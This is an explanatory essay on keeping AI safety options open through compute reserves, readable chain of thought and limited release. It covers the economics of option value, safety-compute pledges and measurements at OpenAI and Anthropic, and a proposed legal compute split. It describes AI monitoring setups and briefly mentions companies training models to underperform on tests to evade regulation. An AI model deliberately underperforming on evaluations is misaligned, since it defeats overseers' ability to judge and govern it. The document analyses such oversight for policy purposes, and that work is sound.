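# Reserving compute and holding back AI capabilities to keep safety options open

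## What does it mean to keep a safety option open?

Keeping a safety option open in artificial intelligence (AI) development means giving something up now so that a protective measure stays possible later. A company might set aside computing power, decide against a particular method of building its systems, or hold a finished system back from sale. These choices cost money or slow the company down, but they preserve the means to respond to dangers that nobody can yet describe in detail. Building and selling AI as usual might otherwise use up those means.

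Economists have studied decisions like this since the 1970s, first about developing natural areas and later about business investment. They found that the usual way of adding up costs and benefits leaves out option value, which is the extra value of a choice that lets you decide later, when you know more. The idea applies fairly well to AI, but only under certain conditions, and a reserve that doesn't meet them can mean giving up a lot for little protection.

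### Three kinds of reserve

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model produces in response to a given input. Training sets the weights. Software runs the model on vast amounts of text or on practice tasks, scores the results, and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this until the results improve. For a leading model, this occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model, to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. A single answer takes little computing, but a company with millions of customers has to produce an enormous number of answers.

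Training and inference both use compute, meaning chips and time on them. Compute is scarce, so a developer has to divide it among training the next model, running existing models for its own staff, running them for paying customers (external inference), and research on making AI systems safer. The fraction that goes to safety research is the developer's safety share. This figure means little without a stated total and time period. For a company that is growing fast, a tenth of all the chips it will own next year is a much bigger commitment than a tenth of the chips it owned last spring.

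The most familiar reserve is compute. Suppose a developer decides in January to reserve a tenth of its chips that year for safety work, before its researchers have settled which experiments matter most. If they find in June that a new model behaves strangely under test, they can investigate at once, without having to argue with the sales department for chips.

A less obvious way to keep a safety option open is to decline to build AI in a certain way. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. People and monitoring software can inspect this reasoning, called the chain of thought, for signs of cheating or an unsafe plan. Suppose engineers discover that a model would work faster if it reasoned in strings of numbers that no human can read. A developer that declines the change gives up some performance but keeps a way to check the model, including with methods that nobody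 has invented yet.

A developer can also keep a safety option open by withholding or limiting a model's release. If it has doubts about a new model, it could keep the weights on its own machines and sell access to a few hundred vetted customers, whom it could cut off within hours if trouble appeared. If it instead published the weights (known as open weights), anyone could copy, run and alter the model, and the developer would have no way to recall copies from computers all over the world.

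Only the set-aside chips are a reserve in the everyday sense of a stock kept for later. Declining a design or limiting a release reserves an ability, such as reading a model's reasoning or switching a product off. A developer exercises an option when it acts on what it has reserved, by using the chips or cutting off the customers. It may hold an option for years and rightly never exercise it, because the bad news it prepared for never came.

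### Where option value comes from

The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered a natural resource that could be developed now or later but never restored, where information about the consequences would arrive over time. Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) later set out the argument using two periods. Development in the first period brings a known benefit. In the second period it brings either a further benefit or a loss, with given probabilities, and anyone who has waited learns which before deciding whether to develop.

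An analyst in a hurry replaces the uncertain second-period result with its average, and compares developing with preserving on that basis. The trouble is that this treats the later decision as already made. Someone who has preserved the resource will develop it if the news is good and leave it alone if the news is bad. What counts for that person is the average of the better choice in each case, which is never lower than the better choice given the average. In symbols, with X for the second-period result of developing and E for the expected value (the average weighted by probability):

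E[max(X, 0)] ≥ max(E[X], 0)

Arrow and Fisher called the gap between the two sides quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann compare it to a shadow tax on development. If the hurried analyst subtracts it from the apparent benefit of developing now, they reach the right decision.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same conclusion in the same year, using the example of a plan to run a ring road around Paris through public forests. He proved that replacing uncertain quantities with their averages leads to irreversible decisions more often than is optimal, even when the decision-maker is indifferent to risk. So a preference for waiting in AI decisions, which people sometimes attribute to timidity, can also come from maximizing expected value.

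Two decades later, Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, built a theory of business investment on the same two facts, that most investments are hard to reverse and that the economic environment stays uncertain. Their option value differs slightly from quasi-option value, and the difference has confused even economists. Traeger (2013) explains it in *What's the Option?*. Quasi-option value measures what learning adds for someone who has already chosen to postpone, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value measures what the freedom to postpone adds over a now-or-never choice. Waiting is the right decision if Dixit and Pindyck's value is positive, but a positive quasi-option value means only that waiting is worth something, and going ahead may still be worth more.

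In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and then returns either 4 or nothing, with equal chances, so going ahead today is worth 1 on average. A decision-maker who waits one period learns the outcome first and can skip the project if it would fail. This raises the average value to 1.5, but that value arrives a period later. If a unit of value next period counts for less than two-thirds of a unit today, going ahead today is better, even though learning still has a positive value.

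In Arrow and Fisher's account, irreversibility lowers the benefits of an action, and those reduced benefits are then weighed against its costs as usual. People arguing for holding AI back sometimes overlook this second step. The fact that a deployment can't be undone is a reason to recalculate whether it is worthwhile, but deploying may still be the right choice.

### A worked example

A hypothetical case shows how much depends on the details. A developer has a finished model that would earn 10 in each of two periods if deployed. The model has a 0.2 probability of being harmful, and if it is, having it deployed in period two loses 80 instead of earning 10. At the end of period one, the developer learns whether the model is harmful, even if it has not deployed it. For simplicity, gains in both periods count equally.

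| Choice in period one | Total if the model is safe (0.8) | Total if it is harmful (0.2) | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy, with no way back | 20 | −70 | 2 |
| Wait, then deploy only if safe | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Deploy, with the right to withdraw at a cost of 5 | 20 | 5 | 17 |

Deploying irreversibly is worth 10 from period one, plus 8 from the likely good outcome in period two, minus 16 for the possible bad one, for a total of 2. Never deploying is worth 0, so an analyst who compares only these two choices would approve deployment. Waiting is worth 8. Traeger's definitions give a quasi-option value of 8, because postponing would be worth nothing without the information, and a value of 6 for being free to postpone, which is the 8 from waiting minus the 2 from deploying now.

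Launching and waiting both yield the expected 8 from a safe model in period two, so that amount does not affect the comparison. Waiting forgoes 10 in period one but avoids 16 of expected harm. Similarly, Fisher and Hanemann's condition for going ahead contains the immediate benefit and the possible loss, but not the size of the good outcome. In this set-up, a higher estimate of the long-run good from a safe model does not strengthen the case for launching it today, because those who wait will get that good too. A higher benefit during the delay would strengthen the case, and so would a lower chance of harm. With these numbers, launching becomes the better choice once the chance of harm falls below one in eight.

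Being able to withdraw the model affects the decision far more than small adjustments to the probabilities. If the developer loses only 5 by withdrawing it, deploying now is worth 17, because a harmful model causes a loss of 5 in period two instead of 80. Deploying now is then better than waiting, unless the loss from withdrawal exceeds 50. Anyone who wants both caution and the benefits of early deployment should therefore care a great deal about what keeps that loss small.

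Few real cases sit at either end of this range. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a post on an effective altruism discussion site, treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how far a step's effects would fade on their own if people stopped sustaining them, and how far people could reverse those effects by trying. A developer that shuts off a model immediately stops new uses, but this doesn't undo what customers have already done with it. Below, a step counts as reversible if someone can undo it without unacceptable expense or other losses. How reversible it is depends on how much they can undo and what they would have to give up to do so.

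The example cannot represent one kind of loss. Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility* that the word can refer either to the value of staying flexible, which is option value, or to the loss of something unique, which no later gain replaces. The 80 in the example is an ordinary loss, measured in the same units as the 10. If the harm were the death of many people, some readers would refuse to put a number on it, and their reasons for waiting would then have little to do with option value.

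### Learning by waiting and learning by use

The figure of 8 for waiting assumes that somebody finds out during period one whether the model is harmful, although nobody is using it. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. In dependent learning, only the development itself brings the information. They illustrate dependent learning with oil off California, where a company drills exploratory wells to find out whether the rock under the sea holds commercial quantities. Their example of independent learning is the medicinal value of wild plants, which biologists can study without anyone clearing the land.

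AI has hazards of both sorts. A developer can test whether a model will give instructions for making a weapon without selling the model to anyone. It is much harder to establish in a laboratory how a large population of users will come to depend on a model, or what uses criminals will find for it. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was more common in environmental decisions, but they insisted that the question is empirical. It is empirical for AI too, and the answer will probably differ from one hazard to the next.

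Independent learning also takes effort, because even "learning by waiting" depends on somebody doing research. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, observes that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. In the worked example, without research the developer knows no more at the start of period two than it did before. Deploying would then be worth 8 minus 16, so the developer declines, and waiting has been worth 0.

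Compute for safety research and a delayed release are therefore worth much more together than apart. Delaying without doing the research is worth 0. Doing the research but launching irreversibly in the meantime is worth 2, because the answer arrives too late to act on. Doing both is worth 8, before subtracting the cost of the research. A developer that cannot withdraw a release after launch should be willing to pay up to 6 for research that delivers the answer in time.

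Waiting can be better than launching even if the research is imperfect, but the research has to be fairly good. Suppose the tests never flag a safe model as harmful but miss some harmful ones. Waiting is then worth 8 minus 16 times the fraction of harmful models missed. The irreversible launch is worth 2, so waiting is better only if the tests catch more than five in eight harmful models. If the tests are weaker, the developer loses a period of benefits and still takes much of the risk.

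If the information comes only from use, waiting is worth 0, as before, because nothing happens that would change anyone's mind. The irreversible launch is still worth 2, so it is the better choice, an uncomfortable result for anyone who thinks of delay as the cautious default. In the French-language article *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier reaches a similar conclusion in theory, that the usual argument for waiting can disappear when only an irreversible commitment brings new information. Charlier illustrates this with the release of genetically modified organisms.

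Suppose the developer can run a pilot for a small group in period one, earn 1, find out whether the model is harmful, and stop without loss if it is. The pilot is worth 9, which is 1 plus the 8 from deploying a safe model in period two. That is better than either waiting or launching irreversibly. A full launch that the developer can withdraw for 5 is still better, at 17, because full-scale use also reveals whether the model is harmful. The pilot is worth more than a full launch only if withdrawal costs more than 45.

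The case for a pilot depends on whether a small trial reveals what a large deployment would. Fisher and Hanemann describe the relation between the amount of development and the amount learned as an information production function, and they criticise the convenient assumption that any development, however slight, yields all the information. If the developer learns nothing from a pilot with a few hundred users about dangers that appear only among millions, the pilot is worth 1, which is less than the irreversible launch. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), whose author works at a venture capital firm, presents an economic model of companies adopting AI with a comparable condition. In that model, a pilot is better than plain waiting exactly when the capability it builds is worth more than the pilot costs.

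The value of keeping an option open depends on how hard the step is to reverse, whether anyone will learn anything, and how the learning happens. With the same model and the same danger, delay can be worth 8 or 0. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* reaches much the same conclusion without the arithmetic. It argues that delay can be better only if the decision-maker expects to be better informed later or expects the action to become more beneficial. It adds that delay often reduces the benefits and sometimes means missing the opportunity altogether.

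### When a reserve is not an option

The calculations so far assume that the developer will withdraw its model if it learns the model is harmful. Research on business strategy gives reason to doubt this. In the 1990s managers began to talk about "real options", applying the logic of financial options to investments in plant, technology and new markets. A company makes a small first investment, watches how things develop, and then either commits in full or drops the project. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, objected that many such projects are not options. Tewari summarizes their warning by saying that an option needs a credible right, a bounded loss and a real later decision about whether to exercise it.

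A safety reserve can lack a right to the compute, a limit on losses, or a plan for deciding whether to stop. If the head of product can reassign the safety team's chips whenever demand is high, the team has no right to them. If a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer limit its losses by switching the model off, because it cannot switch off other people's copies. And if nobody is responsible for deciding whether to stop on a certain date or at a certain warning sign, the project will continue by default.

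Adner and Levinthal concentrate on that later decision. They argue that an investment is flexible because the investor can abandon it, not because the investor pays in instalments. With a financial option, the decision is easy to recognise, because the market quotes a price that the holder's behaviour does not move, and the contract has an expiry date. They call this "wait and see", whereas a company developing a technology has to "act and see". The company's work changes the project's prospects, its staff produce the evidence about how the project is going, and no contract sets a deadline for the decision.

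Under those conditions it is very hard to prove that a project has failed. A team that misses its target might still reach it with more time, more money or another method. Similarly, however many times a developer has failed to make a troubling model safe, someone can propose another round of training, and no experiment can prove that it would be useless. The people nearest the project will usually want to try it. Adner and Levinthal distinguish executives, who hold a portfolio of options and can lose one without much pain, from the managers of a single project, whose careers depend on it. Sunk costs and overconfidence also make people reluctant to stop. Staff at one technology firm Adner and Levinthal spoke to used the name "death row" for projects that the company had formally recognised should end but kept reprieving.

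Suppose that the developer in the worked example, on learning that its model is harmful, withdraws it, taking the loss of 5, only with some probability *u*. Deployment is then worth 2 + 15*u*. This is 17, as before, if the developer is certain to act, but 9.5 if *u* is 0.5. If *u* is below 0.4, the developer would do better to wait, assuming that it would at least not launch a model it already knew to be harmful. That assumption is plausible because not launching a model is usually easier than withdrawing one, but a developer under enough pressure might fail to do either.

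Adner and Levinthal's remedy is for the company to fix deadlines, milestones and stopping criteria before it begins, and to accept that it will sometimes stop a project that would have succeeded. In ordinary innovation the loss can be large, because failed projects often lead to unexpected discoveries. The balance looks different for AI safety. In the example, the developer loses 10 if it stops a safe model by mistake and 80 if it fails to stop a harmful one. A developer facing those stakes should want rules that err on the side of stopping. It still can't fix everything in advance, because the reserve exists to meet dangers that nobody could specify beforehand. It can hardly write down the exact finding that will trigger a withdrawal, but it can write down who decides, on what date, and what happens if they cannot agree.

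### Four tests for a reserve

From all this one can draw four tests to put to any proposed reserve, whether it consists of chips, a design or a release.

A safety option is open only if it will still exist when someone needs it. Unused chip time can't be saved for later, so a compute reserve has to be a claim on future chips, and somebody has to honour that claim. A model held back from release stops being a reserve if thieves take its weights, and loses some of its value as a reserve if a rival releases something similar.

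Keeping a safety option open means preserving something people can actually use for safety. Safety researchers cannot do much with chips unless they also have access to the models they want to study and the software and staff to run experiments. A readable chain of thought helps an overseer only to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its answer.

Keeping a safety option open requires someone who will use it. That person or body needs the authority to stop a training run or withdraw a product, must hear bad news in time, and must not stand to lose too much by acting on it.

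Whether the option protects more than the developer gives up for it depends on the other three questions. In the worked example, a dependable right to withdraw raises the best available result from 8 to 17, so the developer should give up at most 9 to have it. Suppose instead that the right has an 80 per cent chance of surviving until the developer needs it, an 80 per cent chance of working if it survives, and an 80 per cent chance that someone uses it if it works. The chance that all three happen is about 51 per cent. Deployment is then worth about 9.7, so the developer should give up at most about 1.7 for the right.

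## Did safety teams get the compute they were promised?

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment and gave itself four years to find ways to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people, which nobody yet knew how to do. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Ten months later it disbanded the team, and people familiar with its work told a reporter that the team had never received anything close to that amount.

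### Twenty per cent of what?

OpenAI promised its safety team 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by July 2023. The announcement did not give the total, specify whether "secured" included chips on order, or set a schedule. According to one source in Kahn's (2024) *Fortune* article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, the team never learned whether the figure meant 20 per cent each year for four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

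Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 chips, and call one chip running for one year a chip-year. The table shows what each reading of the promise would have required. The bottom row is a stronger promise that OpenAI did not make, to provide a fifth of the chips it has each year. The last column assumes the number of chips doubles every year, which gives the company 1,500 chip-years over the whole period.

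| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total chip-years | Share of all chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 stock each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the 2023 stock each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 1% for three years, the rest in the fourth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 20% of each year's growing stock | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |

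So the team might have been due 20 chip-years in its first year, or only 1. Even on the most generous reading of the actual wording, the 20 chips would fall from a fifth of the company's stock at the start to 2.5 per cent by the fourth year.

Compute at a leading developer can grow faster than that. Anthropic, the OpenAI rival that makes the Claude models, spent $2.33 billion on compute in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Spending is only a rough guide to the number of chips. But if a company started with 100 chips and its stock grew at that pace for three years, 20 of the original chips would be about a third of one per cent of the total.

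A shrinking share of compute may still be enough. If a research programme needs a certain number of experiments, the number of chips matters more than the percentage. Leaving most of the compute use until late isn't suspicious in itself either, because OpenAI's stated plan was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. (Alignment means getting AI systems to behave as people intend.) But experiments on the newest models need more compute as the models grow, so a fixed stock of chips can run fewer of them each year.

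Many readers thought the promise was bigger than it was. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20 per cent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", omitting the words "to date". Without them, the pledge sounds like the bottom row of the table.

### What the Superalignment team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that Superalignment got its chips through OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reassesses every quarter, and that the team got far less than 20 per cent. Researchers at OpenAI could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but leadership routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team published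 a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said that the compute shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

These sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or company shares, and some may have had grievances. But Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, said much the same under his own name. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

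The sources disagreed about when the problem began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the board, with Sutskever's vote, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said it had been there from the start. Kahn's sources also said that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win it compute. If they were right, the team's compute depended on one man's standing, and the team lost that protection when its relations with management were at their worst.

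None of this quite proves that OpenAI broke its promise. The company had dedicated the compute to a problem, not to a single team, and had said it expected many teams to contribute. Less than one year of the four-year period had passed. The refusals are harder to reconcile with the pledge, because OpenAI turned down requests from its main alignment team while that team's share was far below 20 per cent.

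OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and saying that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". Kahn took this to mean that they were shifting the emphasis from theoretical work on future models to testing models under development. They did not mention the 20 per cent in the passages he quotes.

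Later in 2024, according to The Decoder, Altman reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing resources for "safety measures". Unlike the 2023 promise, this wording has no date attached, which suggests a share of the company's current total, and that would be much larger than the stock of July 2023. But "safety measures" also covers far more than the control of superhuman systems. In 2023 OpenAI had described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safe, whereas under the later wording those efforts could count towards the 20 per cent. Alignment researchers might therefore get much more than before, or nothing extra.

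The original four years end in July 2027. Less than eleven months before that date, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was continuing to invest aggressively in alignment research, and that safety and alignment work would be the first to move into its newly secured computing environments. It did not say what share of its compute alignment research receives, so these statements don't show whether OpenAI has kept either version of the promise.

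### Six per cent in one week

Anthropic has published a measurement of its safety compute rather than a promise. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, proposed three things for AI companies to report, including how they allocate compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Safety work here includes alignment, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and evaluations (tests of how a model behaves), according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

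The total here is research compute, which excludes the chips that serve Anthropic's customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66 per cent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, or $5.93 billion. If the July week was typical, and if research compute roughly matches the Tom's Hardware category, safety research took about 4 per cent of all Anthropic's compute, or about $360 million every six months.

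The same $360 million would have been about 30 per cent of what Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025. Anthropic's 6 per cent is an estimate of actual use in 2026, and OpenAI's 20 per cent was an intention from 2023, as a share of a much smaller total, so comparing them doesn't show which company cares more about safety.

One week is also a small sample. If a company starts a huge training run, its safety share falls that week even if its safety researchers keep all their chips. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic called its estimates conservative. Anthropic also warned that compute is an imperfect measure of safety effort because some of the research depends more on skilled people. That is fair, since a researcher working out a proof on a whiteboard uses no chips. But Anthropic decided what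 to count as safety work, and some of that work, such as testing whether a model follows instructions reliably, is also useful to a sales team.

Anthropic also gave a figure for research done by AI agents. Mint and Infobae both report that about 12 per cent of the compute for this research went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead describes the 12 per cent as agents' share of all research compute, but the other reports are probably right, since they agree with each other.

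The figure matters because AI systems are doing more of the work of building AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to track this change, partly because existing data cannot show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. A safety share of 12 per cent among agents, against 6 per cent overall, is mildly encouraging, but the difference may only reflect that the largest training runs, which use the most compute, fall outside what Anthropic counts as the agents' work.

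### One pool and many claims on it

In October 2026 Anthropic published a prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. It describes the company's compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. In September, The Indian Express reported on a draft that Reuters had reviewed, and said that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers. The draft did not disclose how much Anthropic had spent on safety.

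If a model behaves strangely in testing, a company that pools its compute can move thousands of chips to the problem within days, while a company with a fixed safety partition might be limited to that partition. But this works only if safety has some claim on the pool that other users cannot outbid, and the commercial pressure on Anthropic's pool is strong. The company says that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.38 billion on compute to serve customers and took in $16.29 billion, or nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar of that compute. The next dollar might earn less than the average, but whoever decides to keep chips on safety research still has to turn down a lot of money every quarter.

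A prospectus is meant to attract investors, and the blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic is playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety so that it looks more like a normal company. If so, Anthropic may do more for safety than the filing suggests. But investors who relied on the filing could reasonably object if safety research later takes a much larger share of the company's compute.

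### The cost of monitoring

In its August 2026 post, OpenAI estimated that its expanded automated monitoring of its own models used compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", a figure unrelated to the 2023 pledge. For models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitoring covers trial-and-error training and evaluations in which the model can use tools, such as a program for running code. Trial-and-error training counts as inference here because the model has to run to produce its attempts. For Astra, a newer model that OpenAI thought might be capable of very serious cyberattacks, the monitoring covers all use with tools. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything worrying to AI investigators that use more compute, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can read.

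This monitoring uses compute for as long as the monitored work runs. If the work uses 100 chips, monitoring takes about 20 more. Researchers can't borrow those 20 chips without leaving something unwatched, and when the work ends, the monitoring leaves no reserve of compute for investigating a new danger. In the terms used earlier, OpenAI is exercising an option, because it kept the ability to read its models' reasoning and is now spending compute to use it.

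The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports a spokesperson's statement that the company would not pass the cost on to customers. The company did not say how much of its total compute it monitors. At a rate of 20 per cent, monitoring would add 2 per cent to OpenAI's total compute use if it covers a tenth of that compute, and 10 per cent if it covers half.

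Counting monitoring as safety compute would make a developer's reported safety share misleading. A developer might spend 6 of its 100 units of research compute on safety research, then use 10 additional units to monitor 50 units. It could now report that 16 of its 110 units, or 14.5 per cent, go to safety. The reported share would more than double even though the safety researchers still had the same 6 units.

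One advantage of monitoring over the Superalignment pledge is that OpenAI requires monitoring as a condition of doing the risky work. Compute for monitoring therefore grows with that work, and no team has to apply for it each quarter.

### Compute for researchers outside the companies

Some safety researchers get their compute from outside the AI companies. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, gives outside researchers free time on its own cluster of chips. The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, offers cloud computing alongside grants. An AI company's managers cannot take this compute back when a product launch runs short, so in one respect these researchers are more secure than the Superalignment team was. But the amounts are tiny compared with what a leading developer runs, and outsiders usually cannot study a company's unreleased models,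 where a new danger may well show up first. Outside compute therefore supports a different kind of research and doesn't replace a reserve inside the companies.

### Writing a promise that someone can check

Suppose OpenAI had instead promised in 2023 that, in every quarter until July 2027, researchers working on aligning future systems could use up to 5 per cent of the chip time the company spends on training and research. Product testing and monitoring would not count towards the 5 per cent. The head of alignment could claim this time without anyone's approval, and an outside evaluator would report each quarter how much the team used and how many requests the company refused.

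A promise of 5 per cent would have been better than the promise of 20, even though the figure is arbitrary and sounds much less impressive, because it is a share of a defined total that grows with the company. A quarterly schedule also fits how OpenAI already budgets and would expose a shortfall within three months. Under the actual wording, the company could always say that most of the compute was still to come. The right to use the chips would belong to someone who wants them for safety, rather than to an executive who has other projects to supply.

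The promise lets researchers use the chips but does not oblige them to use them all. A strict quota would tempt a team with no experiments ready to run pointless ones. Because use is optional, the number of refused requests matters. A team that uses 2 per cent is probably short of staff or ideas if the company has refused it nothing, but if the company has refused a dozen requests, the reserve is not working. A figure like Anthropic's 6 per cent does not show which is true.

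Outside evaluation may be the hardest part to get right. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and to have them monitor measures like the ones in its September post. An early example of such access is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose when Anthropic had removed something. But to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

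Checking a safety share should require less secrecy than that. An evaluator could confirm that the share was above 5 per cent without revealing how many chips the company owns or what it trains on them. For the confirmation to be worth anything, the evaluator would need to see records of individual computing jobs and decide for itself which were safety research.

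## Would a required safety share of compute work?

Deciding which computing jobs count as safety research is hard even when a company reports its figures voluntarily. A legal minimum would make it harder, because a company could meet it by relabelling other work as safety research. The most detailed proposal for such a minimum tries to prevent this by requiring companies to publish the research, whatever the results. An economic model that uses the same proposal's estimates of danger suggests that a required share could lower the risk substantially. The size of the reduction depends on how well safety research works, which nobody has measured.

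### Seventy, twenty-five and five

The proposal appears in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group known for its forecasts of AI development. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had just signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. The paper is the result of most of a week's work on how the government might pace development within the US, and it calls its ideas tentative.

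The proposal would require each leading developer to spend at least 70 per cent of its compute on external inference and at least 25 per cent on safety research that it publishes. At most 5 per cent would remain for capability research, meaning the training and experiments that make models more powerful. These percentages are only examples, and the proposal sets no period for measuring compute use, which a law would have to do. If the period were one year, a company could use all its chips for capability research for 18 days and stay within the 5 per cent limit.

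The large share for customers lets companies keep earning money while they develop new models more slowly, and it causes most of the slowdown. The AI Futures Project notes that a minimum for external inference could pace development by itself, as could a safety minimum if the government set it high enough. A 100 per cent inference minimum amounts to a pause, but it leaves no chips for safety research. The AI Futures Project combines the two minimums as a compromise between what companies could accept and what safety requires. Its researchers are confident that strict limits would make sense by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, but they disagree about whether to start sooner.

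*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) had earlier urged large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, roughly as much as they spend on capabilities. That is a share of research money, while the 2026 proposal sets a share of all compute. If a company used 55 per cent of its chips for research of every kind, a third of that would be about 18 per cent of its total. Under the 70/25/5 split, safety would get five-sixths of research compute, so the 2026 proposal goes much further than its 25 per cent share makes it seem.

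### Publishing instead of classifying

Some research helps both safety and sales, such as making a model follow instructions reliably. A regulator who had to decide whether to count it as safety research would be arguing with people who know far more about it. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be mixed in this way, so under its proposal, auditors would instead check whether the company has published the code and results, which is easier. A company that used its safety compute to make models more powerful would pay for all the chips, and its competitors would get the benefit through the published work.

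The incentive is somewhat weaker than that suggests. If the law requires a company to use a quarter of its compute for published work, the chips cost the same whichever kind of work it chooses. Publishing a discovery removes the chance to use it to get ahead of rivals, but a discovery that helps the whole industry sell more could still be worth more to the company than a safety result that earns nothing.

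That may be the more important motive. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three companies racing for commercial leadership. In the model, if every company immediately published its capability findings, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan adds that in practice companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. The 70/25/5 proposal is also less open than this ideal, because it shares the work done on safety compute but leaves the remaining 5 per cent secret.

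Publication also makes the safety research less useful. A company that has to release everything its safety team works with will not want the team to use its best production code and algorithms. The team might then study older or simplified systems, where a danger found only in the newest model would not appear. To reduce this problem, the AI Futures Project proposes that companies publish all results by default, and all code except what is exempted in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure that any progress on capabilities was published.

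Those appeals bring back some of the problem that publication was supposed to remove, because an auditor has to recognise capability progress before insisting that it be published. Still, judging a few disputed files is easier than classifying a quarter of a company's computing jobs, and outsiders can check the published part. A company could also meet its minimum by donating the compute to safety non-profits, and it would then have no say in which projects used it.

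The authors are unsure enough about all this to recommend starting with a minimum of about 5 per cent, which is low enough that little harm would follow if companies effectively used all of it for capabilities. The government would adjust the publication rules until the work produced safety progress without much capability progress, and only then raise the minimum to something like 25 per cent. Anthropic may already use around 4 per cent of its compute for safety research, so a 5 per cent minimum would not add much there. The initial minimum would mainly be a way to find out whether publication works.

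In an alternative that the AI Futures Project considers about as good, companies would keep their safety research private, and auditors would check that it was safety research and estimate how much each company would gain from using the findings in its products. Safety teams could then work on the real systems, but the scheme would again depend entirely on the auditors' judgement.

### Ways around the minimums

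A company could also meet the inference minimum but defeat its purpose. It could sell access to an outside firm that uses the model to generate training data and sells the data back. The compute would count as external inference while helping the company prepare to train a stronger model. The company could also use its customers' conversations as training data. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customer data or anything else they retain from external use. It thinks harsh penalties, combined with interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers, might be enough to enforce this, though it would prefer auditors with extensive access.

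Other gaps are harder to close. Before a strict limit began, a company could stockpile generated data for later training. Its engineers could also keep finding ways to run models with fewer chips, because the limit would restrict only computing. And since the government would adjust the minimums based on the models' capabilities, a company might train its models to do badly on the relevant tests. The authors think auditors could catch this by training a model further on the tested tasks to see what it can do, and by having AI systems search the company's research records for signs of deliberate underperformance.

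### What a lower research share does to speed

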